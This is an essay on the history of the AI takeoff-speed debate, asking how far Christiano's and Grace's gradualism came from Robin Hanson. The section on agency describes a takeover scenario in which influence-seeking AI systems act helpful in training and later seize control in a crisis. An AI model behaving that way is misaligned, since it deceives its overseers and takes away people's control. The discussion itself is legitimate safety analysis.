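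Soon afterwards, a student competition at Berkeley for clear summaries of AI safety writing produced a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Yudkowsky and Christiano. Its author wrote that the disagreement "can approximately be traced to Paul's 2018 post". The author had first come across the dispute in Alexander's article, summarized both positions as Alexander had described them, and urged everyone to read him, so the author had read the prelude about Hanson and left it out. The sentence is defensible as a description of the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Christiano, since Hanson was not a party to it, but newcomers who start with the summary will think the question arose about ten years later than it did. Most of the forgetting probably happens this way, without anyone deciding to drop Hanson, because each new summary begins with the people it is mainly about.

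Some people in the community continued to mention Hanson. One comment about terminology refers to the question "Grace/Hanson/Christiano care about", as if the three obviously belonged together. Another commenter, defending LessWrong against the charge that it was stuck in 2008, said the debate had become one between Yudkowsky on one side and Christiano and Cotra on the other. The commenter wrote that Hanson's views had seemed much more plausible a decade earlier and looked "increasingly silly" now that large general-purpose models had arrived and people expected AGI sooner. This commenter knew who had argued first, but thought Hanson had lost his place in the debate because events had made his views less plausible.

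### What Hanson has asked for

Before the gradualist essays appeared, Hanson was already complaining about a lack of discussion. In the summer of 2017 he wrote on Overcoming Bias that AI risk had become "something of an industry", and that as far as he could tell foom was still the main reason for society to worry about it. He found almost no recent discussion of how likely foom was, and nothing as deep as his exchange with Yudkowsky. He thought even Bostrom's book basically assumed foom.

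Hanson cared about this because he thought it affected the case for funding safety research early. He argued that firms, cities and nations are more powerful and smarter than most individuals, but law, competition, social norms and politics keep them under control. He saw no reason why the same methods should fail with AI unless a small system could suddenly become stronger than the rest of the world put together. In his view, anyone who thought that unlikely had much less reason to fund safety research early. About six months later, Christiano and AI Impacts published just the sort of assessment he had found missing. They agreed with him about sudden jumps but kept working on safety.

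On 5 September 2019, Asya Bergal and Robert Long interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts, which published the transcript that November. Hanson said he had kept writing on the subject over the years but got "very little engagement". He and Yudkowsky had debated early on, but by his account Yudkowsky and others then got funding and recognition and "just stopped engaging critics". He conceded that this made some sense. He seemed more annoyed that people worried about AI risk would rush to correct a high-status person's careless quip on a conference panel, yet not respond to critics who had thought about the matter for much longer. He suggested that AI Impacts apply for funding to bring the two sides together.

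Taken literally, the complaint was too strong, because Christiano, the most prominent gradualist, had engaged with Hanson within the previous few months. That April, Hanson had criticized a post of Christiano's. He read it as saying that smarter agents are harder for their employers to control, and objected that economists' research on the problem doesn't show this. Christiano replied that he hadn't been making that argument, which left Hanson "kind of baffled". The exchange was about why AI might be dangerous, though, and not about how suddenly it would arrive.

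Hanson had several openings in the interview to claim credit, and he took none of them. He had noticed the turn away from foom, saying that "over time, it seems like more people have distanced themselves from that scenario," and then complained that he had not heard as many new reasons for starting safety work early. Later he said, as a professional economist, that people with good economic arguments about AI ought to bring them to economists for criticism. Bergal answered that the arguments mostly existed "vaguely in people's heads". Bergal had also asked whether there was anything he wished they had asked him, and he said they had been too shy about stating a position he could argue with. He added that he had read nearly all of AI Impacts' blog posts over the years. If he resented the group for using his arguments without naming him, this was an obvious moment to say so.

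Hanson used much of the time to make the case about lumpiness again, with evidence. His most concrete measure was citations, which are distributed in much the same way in every academic field, with the few most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share of the total. Records for the best locomotive since about 1800 also rise fairly smoothly. He accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous seventy years of computing. He also described a test that could count against his view, in which researchers would vary a system's architecture and the effort put into it separately to see which mattered more. If a better architecture improved performance by 10%, his view would stand, but if it made a system ten or a hundred times better, one team could leap ahead.

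The interview also helps explain why gradualists working on safety might not have thought of Hanson as one of their own. He put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He compared building a field of AI safety in 2019 to asking people in the year 1000 to build one for preventing nuclear war. He thought a hundred researchers were probably enough, and worried that the many enthusiasts around them would use up the public's patience long before the danger was real. Bergal told him that most of the people she and her colleagues had been interviewing were more pessimistic than he was but less pessimistic than people at Yudkowsky's institute.

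Hanson (2022) returned to the subject in *Foom update*, posted on Overcoming Bias on 6 May, after people had urged him to change his mind in light of recent AI systems. He wrote that he had argued "at length" against foom and linked to seven earlier pieces, but only to show where he stood. He did not mention Christiano or say that others had come round to his view. He wrote that "far too many" people still treated foom as the default, so it would have been strange for him to demand credit for a change of opinion that he didn't think had gone very far.

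Seven weeks later, Hanson (2022) made his complaint about engagement most plainly, in *Why not wait on AI risk?* He recalled that he had been part of the conversation when it was just starting, though as a relative skeptic. It had since grown much larger, and he wrote, "I seem no longer part of it". He asked others to show him what he was missing. Within days, someone linked the post on LessWrong and invited responses. One commenter replied that Hanson was giving his own argument for safety instead of engaging with the arguments for risk, and that the commenter therefore didn't feel much like engaging with him.

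Hanson's writing on AI has been easy to find. The reading list for *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast episode by Hanson and Hanania, includes six of Hanson's articles on AI published between 2009 and 2022. One of them, "How Lumpy AI Services?", appeared in February 2019, the same year as Drexler's report. In March 2023, Hanson's *AI risk, again* addressed the alarm over ChatGPT and the calls to slow AI down by regulation.

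Hanson does not appear to have claimed anywhere that Christiano, Grace or anyone else owed him credit for the idea of gradual takeoff. His grievance is that people stopped answering him. He could deserve the credit without having asked for it, but anyone who complains that he was denied it is doing so on his behalf.

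## The view that Hanson was acknowledged

Hanson's complaint about engagement doesn't settle whether the gradualists acknowledged him, since people can stop arguing with someone and still give him credit. Christiano credited him in 2018 and 2022, both times in comment threads, where this community does much of its arguing. Other writers named Hanson in more prominent places, but usually for something narrower than the idea of gradual takeoff.

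### Christiano's comments in 2018

The earlier thread is under Christiano's LessWrong introduction to "Takeoff speeds". A reader summed up his argument and found it fairly persuasive, but doubted that other people meant the same things by slow and fast takeoff. Christiano accepted the summary. He agreed that some people use "slow takeoff" for a stronger claim, such as that growth will never speed up drastically, but he thought this was unusual in their circle. He added that "Robin", whom he took as "a central example of a slow takeoff proponent", did not hold the stronger view.

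Another reader said the name suggested a science-fiction world in which human-level robots had been around for decades. Christiano replied that he thought of the typical slow view as an extrapolation of historical trends, with the last forty years of slowing growth as an aberration. He said this was clear in Hanson and Yudkowsky's live debate at Jane Street in 2011, though they had argued about concentration rather than speed. He therefore linked Hanson with a way of forecasting as well as a conclusion. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, suggested that the institute's disagreement with Hanson was more about whether AGI would be a single product invented at a particular time and place. Someone, probably Christiano, replied that he sided with Hanson on that too, but less confidently.

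These comments make it hard to believe that Christiano wanted to pass the position off as new. He knew Hanson's arguments well enough to say in the same thread that he disagreed with many of the details. But the comments are a poor way to inform a newcomer. Christiano wrote only "Robin", which regulars would understand but a search for "Hanson" would miss. The full essay was on his own blog, so anyone who read it only there saw none of this discussion. LessWrong's moderators did feature the post, which probably brought more people to the thread.

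A later reviewer thought the post should not go on a list of the site's best, because it came "from the middle of a conversation" and would be hard to follow for anyone who hadn't read a lot about the foom debate. The reviewer suggested adding links to the background. This suggests that Christiano left out the citation because he was writing for people who already knew who had said what in 2008.

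### Christiano's defence of Hanson in 2022

Four years later Christiano defended Hanson at greater length, in a comment replying to Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. Soares had argued that the important lesson of recursive self-improvement was that a smart enough AI would quickly leave humans far behind, however it got there. He described Hanson as claiming that power lies in culture, so a superintelligence could not outstrip the rest of humanity.

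Christiano answered that Hanson seemed to agree strongly that recursive self-improvement would happen, and only doubted that it would be as local or as fast as Yudkowsky thought. Christiano cited *The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book about a world of brain emulations. As he remembered it, Hanson speculated there that stranger AI systems would follow within a few years of the first emulations, and that these systems could double their productivity in a few weeks. In this scenario, computers would replace the hardware of brains first and the software afterwards.

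According to Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed that Hanson had been wrong to doubt recursive self-improvement, and even more wrong if other drastic changes came first. Christiano objected that Hanson had predicted exactly that order of events. He thought Hanson had held the outline of this view "since 2012 or earlier". Hanson had published much of it in November 2008, in "Emulations Go Foom", so even this friendly account was vague about how early he had proposed it.

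Christiano then described a disagreement with Yudkowsky's side that he thought Soares was missing, and that he believed Hanson and some people at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy shared. He argued that improving AI is one of many jobs people do, so if AI catches up with people at most jobs at around the same time, it will become superhuman at AI research around then too. He expected the timing to vary a good deal between tasks, and guessed that AI would already be superhuman at 15% to 60% of them when it became superhuman at AI research. Even in AI research, people would still be useful for some steps after AI had taken over others, so progress would speed up over years. Firms could also share the improvements, much as they share research now.

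He contrasted this with what he took to be Soares and Yudkowsky's view. In their view, an early AI can improve only parts of its own design and soon runs into diminishing returns. Then a single innovation pushes it past a threshold where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, and it takes off while the rest of the world still looks ordinary. Christiano thought AI would cross this threshold uneventfully and well before takeoff, because self-improvement would at first be slow compared with human abilities.

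Soares conceded that his view did not depend much on self-improvement, and guessed that he or Yudkowsky had once confused the threshold for self-improvement with others, such as whatever separated humans from chimps. But he still thought that it mattered which drastic change came first, and that events so far had undermined Hanson's hypotheses as he understood them. Another commenter sensibly argued that critics shouldn't fault Hanson for denying the importance of recursive self-improvement, but could fairly criticize his forecast that emulations would come before other human-level AI.

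Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's side of the old debate, writing that he had argued that fairly simple algorithms could improve on human brains without a huge library of components scattered across the economy. He had not argued, the commenter said, that nothing impressive would happen before AGI. Christiano's defence therefore clears Hanson of one mistake but doesn't show that he was right about locality. Still, Christiano could have made the whole argument without mentioning Hanson, and he chose to correct the record about him as well. He did so in a reply under someone else's post, where few people would look for the history of Christiano's position.

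### Hanson in the lists of definitions

Matthew Barnett (2020) gave Hanson a more visible place in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, posted on 13 February. Barnett had noticed that people who argued for slow or fast takeoff often meant something different from what he expected, so he collected the definitions he knew. He began with Yudkowsky's foom and followed it with an entry headed "Hansonian 'slow' takeoff". He put "slow" in quotation marks because, as he explained, Hanson had rejected a local takeoff but had not expected growth to be slow.

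Barnett also mentions Hanson when discussing other people's definitions. He wrote that Christiano described takeoff in terms of economic growth rates, "similar to Hanson", and that Drexler's idea of modular AI services "shares groundwork" with Hanson's objection to a local takeoff. Barnett based his own definition of continuous takeoff on Grace's work, then drew on Hanson to identify a problem with it. If history is a series of growth modes, each faster than the last, then extrapolating from past progress fails whenever a new mode begins. For example, someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have underestimated the pace of progress in the nineteenth.

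Barnett also observed that Bostrom seemed to have dropped much of the vocabulary of the 2008 debate and invented his own. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they lasted, with fast ones taking minutes to days and slow ones decades or centuries. Hanson may have received less credit as a result, since people who learned the subject from *Superintelligence* would think first about speed, while his main objection had been about locality.

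Rohin Shah summarized Barnett's post in his Alignment Newsletter that March. He reduced the definitions to three main questions: how local takeoff is, how much clock time it takes, and how far world output departs from its trend. He wrote that the first question roughly corresponded to the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, and that Drexler seemed to share Hanson's position. The newsletter probably reached people who would never read a long thread about terminology.

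Barnett and Shah both named Hanson in the main text, as someone whose position still mattered. They described resemblances, but neither said that Christiano or Drexler had got anything from him. People kept referring back to Hanson in later arguments about the same confusion. Under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a commenter proposed a measure called "human-relative discontinuity/speed" and described it as the closest to what Hanson had meant in the debate.

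### The exchange about agency

Once gradualists no longer relied on a sudden takeover, they had to explain what else might go wrong. Christiano tried to do this in *What failure looks like* (2019), which is set in a world where AI is already used fairly widely.

In the first half, people use AI to pursue goals they can easily measure. Police forces reduce reported crime without necessarily preventing crime, and companies raise profits by manipulating their customers. People correct these measures until the whole system becomes too complicated to correct. The second half concerns AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep whatever performs well in training, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, so developers may select such systems without knowing it. The systems stay helpful as long as that is the best way to gain influence. Then a war or a cyberattack sets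 off many failures at once, and people can't recover control.

Christiano wrote that none of these concerns was new, and thanked the writer Wei Dai for sharpening one example. He did not name Hanson, but had little reason to, since Hanson hadn't proposed these dangers. But a world with AI spread through the economy was much closer to the one Hanson had described than to Yudkowsky's, so Hanson was an obvious person to criticize the essay.

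In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson first recalled his debate with Yudkowsky and remarked that the growing number of people worried about AI had shown "almost no interest in my critique". He then told Christiano that this new fear didn't fit what economists knew about agency, just as he had told Yudkowsky that a foom didn't fit what they knew about growth.

In economics, an agent is someone who works on behalf of another person, called the principal. Principals can't see everything their agents know and do, so agents can often keep some extra benefit for themselves, which economists call agency rent. Hanson thought it plausible that these rents, and the principal's losses, grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. A principal who gets twice as much from an agent then loses about twice as much, but is still better off. Economists' models usually assume that agents are perfectly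 rational, and still typically produce modest losses. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to help run the kingdom. He doubted that the child would do worse by choosing a more capable helper.

Stuart Armstrong quoted this example in his answer that May, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He thought the real question was whether institutions could detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents, and he argued that people couldn't count on them to do so.

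Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) tested Hanson's objection more thoroughly in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*. Davidson had therefore studied one of Hanson's arguments closely three years before he wrote his report on takeoff speeds. When they asked Christiano whether his scenario needed enormous agency rents, he said it didn't. He thought ordinary rents would make AI systems richer and more influential over time, and the danger was that humans, previously the only superpower, would then have a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

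According to this reply, the worst of the disaster lies outside the models Hanson had relied on. Economists calculate how much an agent can extract from a principal, but they don't usually ask whether the agent will, in the essay's example, spend the money on a gun and shoot the principal. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature was consistent with Christiano's scenario but did not address AI systems using their wealth to fight humans. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, so economists had barely studied the case that would matter most with superhuman AI. They also conceded that Hanson's reading of Christiano had been reasonable, because Christiano had written that people would be getting richer only "for a while".

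Hanson objected in the comments that they had misstated his position. He had said that anyone who thought AI was a special case had to argue for it, not that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. He also dismissed their point that agency models are brittle, because people can make the same complaint about any theory. One of the authors replied that the economists they had consulted expected little from models in which the principal doesn't know what the agent can do, since the conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson answered that supply and demand is also a simple model, and that it is useful.

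Hanson was not always so helpful to people who engaged with him. In another thread, a commenter asked him for specific models with a boundedly rational principal and a perfectly rational agent. He said the literature was vast and linked to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent", which left the commenter "very confused".

This exchange is good evidence that the community did not simply ignore Hanson, although the fullest reply came after he had complained to AI Impacts. Carlier and Davidson thanked him and Christiano for comments on their draft. In a footnote, they also credited Hanson with suggesting that people thinking about strange futures look for similar cases in the past, which led them to kings killed by their own protectors. LessWrong's moderators featured the essay, so it was widely read for a post on the site. But Hanson appears in the essay as Christiano's critic, so someone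 who read nothing else would probably take the two men for opponents and would not learn that both had argued against foom.

### Hanson in the growth-economics reports

The clearest statement that Hanson influenced anyone comes from economic history. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman wrote that he "was influenced by" Michael Kremer's 1993 work and Hanson's 2000 work. Kremer had studied population growth over a million years, and Roodman described Hanson as the first to look at economic output over such a long period. The credit was easy to find because it appeared in the main text, on Open Philanthropy's website.

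Roodman may even have been slightly generous to Hanson. Hanson opened his own paper by crediting the economist Brad De Long with combining standard output figures and older population figures into a history of world product since one million BC. Hanson corrected the prehistoric figures before fitting his growth modes to them. Economists routinely name the people whose data and models they use, and the growth reports follow that custom more closely than the blog posts about takeoff.

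Roodman took up Hanson's question but described history differently. He fitted a single curve, in which the economy grows faster as it gets larger, rather than Hanson's separate modes. Like one of Yudkowsky's equations from 2008, this curve reaches infinity in finite time, with a median date of 2047. Output passes $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it. Roodman regarded the infinity as impossible, but the curve fits the past very well, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it.

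Roodman's model fits the nineteenth century less well. He calibrated it on data up to 1700 and ran it forward many times. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these runs, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were similarly unlikely under the model. He took this as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Such a break is easier to explain with Hanson's separate modes than with one smooth curve. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about how to read this history called Hanson's "series of 3 exponentials" the neatest alternative to a curve like Roodman's.

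Roodman also acknowledged Hanson in the title of a separate piece, "Revisiting Hanson's 'Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes'". It appears in the recommended reading for *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea with an economist who studies AI. Anyone who came to the subject through that list would see Hanson's name attached to his work on growth, not to his debate with Yudkowsky.

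Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) examines whether world output might grow by 30% a year, enough to double every two or three years. In the post introducing the report, Davidson said he was building on the work of his colleague Roodman, who had named Hanson as an influence in that work.

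## Whether the later view was the same as Hanson's

Roodman could say exactly what he took from Hanson, but nobody specified what the later work on takeoff took from him. A writer should credit an earlier author only for ideas they share, and Christiano agreed at least partly with three of Hanson's six claims.

| Hanson's claim | Christiano | Grace and Drexler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many small innovations | Broadly agreed, but did not rest his case on it | Grace found at least one very large jump in about a third of the technology trends she studied |
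| No project outgrowing the world | Tended to agree, with less confidence | Drexler's model fits this claim, since AI would be many separate services |
| Economic history as the guide | Agreed, but saw one accelerating curve where Hanson saw separate modes | Grace relied on the histories of particular technologies, and Drexler on how AI research is done |
| Emulations first | Did not take it up | Drexler described software services, not copied brains |
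| Other human-level AI far off | Not part of his argument | Not part of theirs |
| Most safety work can wait | Rejected it | Grace kept her focus on the risks |

Christiano's argument does not involve emulations. In 2021 he expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before AI transformed the world. His argument also gives no date, because it is about what comes just before very powerful AI, whenever that arrives.

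### Messiness and many parts

Christiano explained in 2018 why he didn't build on Hanson's first claim. A reader had restated the essay in terms of the trade-offs AI developers make between good qualities, such as generality and speed. The best combinations available at any time form a frontier. The reader took Christiano to mean that developers are always pushing this frontier outwards to make AI more useful, so it will probably move steadily. Christiano said this was accurate, but added that Hanson makes many more detailed claims, "about things being messy and having lots of parts", which are irrelevant to that conclusion. He disagreed with many of them and thought they "distract from the strongest part of the argument".

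Either argument could be right while the other is wrong. Suppose AI depends on one simple algorithm that improves with more computing power. Hanson would be wrong that AI needs many parts, but someone would still build a smaller and cheaper version first, and if that version was nearly as useful, Christiano would still be right about takeoff. Now suppose that a useful AI needs ten thousand small parts and is useless until almost all of them work. Hanson would be right about the parts, but takeoff could still be sudden.

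"Irrelevant" is too strong, though. Christiano's essay has a section on whether AGI needs some "secret sauce", where he answers, as Yudkowsky and Christiano quote it, that past AI applications have had "a relatively small loading on key-insights". That is nearly Hanson's point about lumpiness, and Christiano's argument partly depends on it. If one insight made most of the difference, the slightly worse AI that came first might lack that insight and might be nearly useless.

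Christiano expected small steps mainly because of how much money would go into AI. In the 2021 chat, he told Yudkowsky that it is easier to improve things people haven't spent much on. A large team at DeepMind could therefore leap ahead in Go, which had mostly attracted small efforts. He expected that by the time AI was close to transforming the world, any new project would be competing with an industry that had already put trillions of dollars into research. This reasoning rules out big jumps in crowded fields but not in neglected ones. Hanson's reasoning, that tools need thousands of small insights, makes no exception for neglected fields, so the two men would disagree about what to expect from a small field that suddenly receives a lot of money.

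### One invention in one place

In his 2018 comment, Bensinger separated his institute's dispute with Hanson, over whether AGI would be one product invented in one place, from its dispute with Christiano. He thought the dispute with Christiano was mostly about whether AGI would be preceded by "proto-AGI", nearly as good as AGI in every strategically important ability. He did not think either dispute was mainly about whether takeoff would take months or years. He usually summarized the institute's position as the view that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of its development. That isn't obviously faster than Christiano's slow takeoff, though Christiano would start counting earlier.

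I can't find a way to make Bensinger's two questions into one.

Hanson's claim that AGI would not be invented in one place and Christiano's claim that it would arrive gradually could each be true without the other. Suppose one laboratory releases a better model every year until one of them can do a scientist's job. AGI would then be a single product made at a particular time and place, as Yudkowsky's institute expected, but nearly-as-good versions would have come first, as Christiano expected. Now suppose AI consists of thousands of services from hundreds of firms, as in Drexler's model, and they add little to world output until one last service lets them run without people. Hanson would be right that nobody invented AGI in one place, but Christiano would be wrong that output would rise gradually.

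Hanson had called the single product the real sticking point, but Christiano seems to have sided with him on it only tentatively, so it was a side opinion for Christiano.

Christiano also had his own reason to doubt that one project would overpower the rest, whereas Hanson had relied on leaks, trade and shared standards. Christiano argued that if a project's AGI would give it a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less a little earlier, gained a fairly large military advantage, and used it to take the project's property. This is much less peaceful than Hanson's picture, and it depends on the rival's weaker AI being nearly as useful in a fight. Yudkowsky replied that the argument also assumes the rival can control its AI easily, and that no project has the sort of technical lead DeepMind had in 2021. In his scenario, the winning system has improved itself and developed nanotechnology,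 and the AI of six months earlier has not done 95% of that.

It is still easy to see why people treat the two views as the same. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes Hanson as saying he never disputed that an AI-based economy would grow faster than today's. For him the issue was how fast one AI system would grow "relative to the entire rest of the world". The page's author thought this sounded like Christiano's scenario and was "not clear" on how the two differed. The two views do sound alike on the growth of the whole economy, but not on the shape of that growth.

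### Two readings of economic history

In his essay, Christiano treats "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth" as normal. In this kind of growth, the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. Each of Hanson's separate modes, by contrast, is plain exponential growth. Christiano's curve belongs to the same family as the explosive equation Yudkowsky used in 2008.

Christiano also accepted the feedback behind that equation. In 2021 he described a point at which AI doubles the speed of AI research. Doubling it again might take another six months, then three months, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into a single year. Hanson had thought that such loops rarely lead to runaway growth. Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about when the loop starts to matter. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving about as fast as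 they were, with a doubling time of around a year, and saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

Hanson's forecast may not count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's doubling test. One can check this with Hanson's formula for combining growth modes, assuming that the old economy doubles every 15 years and the new one every month or every week, and using the two degrees of sharpness he estimated for past transitions.

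| How the new mode takes over | New doubling time | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Christiano's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharply, as farming replaced foraging | One month | 20% | Fast |
| Slowly, as industry replaced farming | One month | 110% | Slow, narrowly |
| Slowly, as industry replaced farming | One week | 23% | Fast |

The test requires growth of at least 100% in those four years, and only one of these cases reaches it. Christiano had cited Hanson as a typical believer in slow takeoff, but if the transition were as sharp as the one to farming, Hanson's forecast would count as a fast takeoff. Christiano seems to have known roughly where the line fell, because he later compared a takeoff just past it to the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times. This doesn't weaken Hanson's argument about locality, since world output can leave its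 old trend very abruptly while thousands of firms share the gains.

### What "slow" suggested

The word "slow" made most of these differences hard to see. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, and "moderate" if it lasted months or years. AI Impacts says his use of "slow" seems to match common usage. Christiano's slow takeoff, with its few years of upheaval, would count as moderate under Bostrom's definitions. One reader told Christiano in 2018 that they would have called a takeoff of a few years fast, since institutions would have little time to respond.

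Another reader suggested naming takeoffs by whether they took decades or years. Christiano asked what that would measure. If the economy doubles in 16 years, then in 8, then 4, then 2, he wrote, "is that takeoff measured in decades or years?" The four doublings take 30 years, but two of them fall in the last six. People who think of AGI as a discrete thing can measure takeoff from when it appears, but Christiano saw a continuing process with no obvious starting point. On this he was close to Hanson.

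A LessWrong writer called Raemon, who had proposed "smooth" and "sharp" in that discussion, returned to the subject in 2024 with *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff took longer in calendar time, but now weakly expected the opposite, because in a smooth takeoff people use AI for AI development early, whereas in a sharp one they don't do so seriously until near the end. Christiano, who had popularized the term "slow takeoff", happened to expect takeoff to be both smoother and later, which made the two ideas easy to confuse. Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude they had plenty of time.

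The replies showed that a better adjective wouldn't settle the matter. One commenter cared most about the time between the first AI that could transform the world and AI that is superhuman in general, and pointed out that this time can be very short even in a smooth takeoff. If transformative AI took 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and superintelligence took 10³⁴, the two could arrive a year apart even if progress were perfectly smooth. Another commenter proposed calling takeoff "economic" if progress happens across the economy and "unilateral" if it happens inside one self-improving system. A third suggested "integrated" and "isolated". Both pairs describe Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky far better than "slow" and "fast" do, though Raemon thought the first pair implied too much about the mechanism.

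The commenter who tried to say what Hanson had meant in 2008 asked how much faster AI intelligence grows than human intelligence. The commenter took Hanson to have argued that humans and AI would advance together because people can learn from AI systems, use them, and share what they learn with each other. If these links are weak, how sudden takeoff looks depends on how fast AI improves in calendar time. If they are strong, people might argue instead about the size of the largest single jumps in ability. Hanson expected strong links and small jumps, but Christiano's 2018 definition doesn't directly measure the strength of the links or the size of the jumps.

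### Confidence and danger

Christiano was also much less sure than Hanson. Astral Codex Ten reported that he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and in a LessWrong comment he put the chance of the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines at perhaps 10–20%. Hanson's figure in 2008 was under 1%, though the two men were not estimating exactly the same event.

Hanson and Christiano differed more about danger. Christiano wrote in 2018 that he expected months, not years, between AI that is better than humans at everything and a "singularity". He didn't think the length of that interval affected strategy, because he expected both events to come "after you've already died if you didn't solve AI alignment". This surprised Raemon, who had thought that by a crazy world Christiano meant an unpredictable one, not one where most people were dead. Hanson wanted most safety work to wait, so acting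 on his conclusions would mean doing nearly the opposite of what Christiano's implied.

### Yudkowsky's single school

Yudkowsky saw much less difference between the two views. On 14 September 2021 he wrote that Christiano's essay seemed to come from the same "hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the old debate. He thought anyone taken in by the essay was the sort of person who "gets taken in by Hanson's arguments in 2008" and is then caught unprepared by AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

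Part of his complaint was that both men take smooth progress as the default, find a reason why each counterexample might not apply, and return to the default without ever describing a concrete course of events. The complaint has some merit. Christiano did go through the arguments for fast takeoff one at a time and conclude that none undermined the continuous view, and Hanson has often said that people who think AI is a special case have to show why. Whether reasoning this way is a fault depends on how good the evidence for the default is.

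Yudkowsky also listed beliefs of Hanson's that he thought the essay largely repeated. The comparison is fair enough for smooth progress in games like Go and for rivals having something 90% as good as AlphaFold 2. But his list began with "domain specificity", the expectation that AI will be good at separate narrow jobs, and Christiano had written almost the reverse. Christiano thought developers could probably already build AI that would learn anything given enough time, but that they hadn't done so because generality didn't yet help performance and the resulting systems would be very slow.

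Yudkowsky admitted that he was tired and had not written calmly. When Christiano later called the remark "bluster", Yudkowsky answered that Christiano belonged to "a distinct and more clueful class" than the early effective altruists who had nodded along with Hanson. The remark is the best evidence that opponents saw Hanson and Christiano as one school, but Yudkowsky soon put some distance between them, and his colleague Bensinger had separated them three years before.

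### The arguments Christiano and Grace added

Yudkowsky's first reaction to the gradualist writing of 2018 is better evidence than his outburst in 2021. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* preserves his early comments on Grace's piece, which he said "already raises the level of debate by a lot". The reply that evolution hadn't been trying to make humans good at science puzzled him. He could imagine one detailed argument that might be behind it, but wasn't sure it was the right one. Yudkowsky had debated Hanson in writing and in person, so he would presumably have recognized this argument if Hanson had been making it all along.

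Christiano's reply about chimps was therefore probably new to the debate, as was his use of it to defend smooth progress in usefulness. Grace and her colleagues added a way of measuring jumps in years of past progress and the argument that developers will pay more to reach a valuable threshold. Christiano's account of how AI could go wrong without a foom was not based on Hanson's conclusions, and Hanson disputed it.

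Christiano shared only part of Hanson's view, but it was an important part. He held versions of Hanson's claims about small steps, locality and economic history. He could have acknowledged this in one sentence of his essay and added in a second that his reasons were mostly different and that he thought the danger far more urgent than Hanson did.

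## Whether the later view came from Hanson

Christiano held versions of three of Hanson's claims, but he could have reached them independently, even if Hanson stated them first. He could also have learned them from Hanson and still been the one who persuaded everybody else. The dates are the easiest thing to check. Hanson made the claims well before Christiano did, though other people had made some of Hanson's points earlier.

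### Who got there before Hanson

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Yudkowsky credited him with it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good with approval in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution. Both men anticipated Yudkowsky's view more than Hanson's.

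By 1998 Vinge allowed for a slower takeoff. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), a message that Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, he sorted possible futures into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no recognizable singularity. He thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he said that a soft takeoff would last years, and that people might disagree about when it began and ended, while a hard one might take less than a hundred hours. He cited Hans Moravec's *Robot* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* on soft takeoff. Moravec, a roboticist, expected several generations of robots, about a decade apart, before machines matched people. Kurzweil, an inventor, extrapolated from smooth trends in computing.

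Anyone who followed this literature before 2008 could therefore have come across gradual takeoff without reading Hanson. But those two books date from 1999 and 2005, after Hanson's first papers on the subject. People also disagreed about which view Moravec held. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), an exchange on the same mailing list, Yudkowsky described Moravec as a fellow believer in a "Strong Singularity", but Hanson wasn't sure that Yudkowsky and Moravec meant the same thing by it.

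In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argued that a single invention was unlikely to speed up the whole economy quickly, because when one input gets cheap, the others become bottlenecks. Even if electricity cost nothing to generate, for example, consumers would still pay most of the current price, because most of it covers distribution. He thought that all new technologies together might bring very fast growth in about 150 years.

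The philosopher Max More came closest to stating Hanson's view on locality before Hanson did. Both men commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, in responses that Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*. Hanson argued that the easiest improvements come first, so making yourself 1% smarter can get harder as you get smarter. More argued that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, and so would mostly have to work at the pace of the organizations around it. He expected a "Surge" instead of a singularity. His argument is close to the claim Hanson set out on Overcoming Bias ten years later, that no project will outgrow the world. At the time of the 1998 discussion, Hanson acknowledged the overlap, writing in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that he and More had both objected to how fast Vinge expected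 things to happen.

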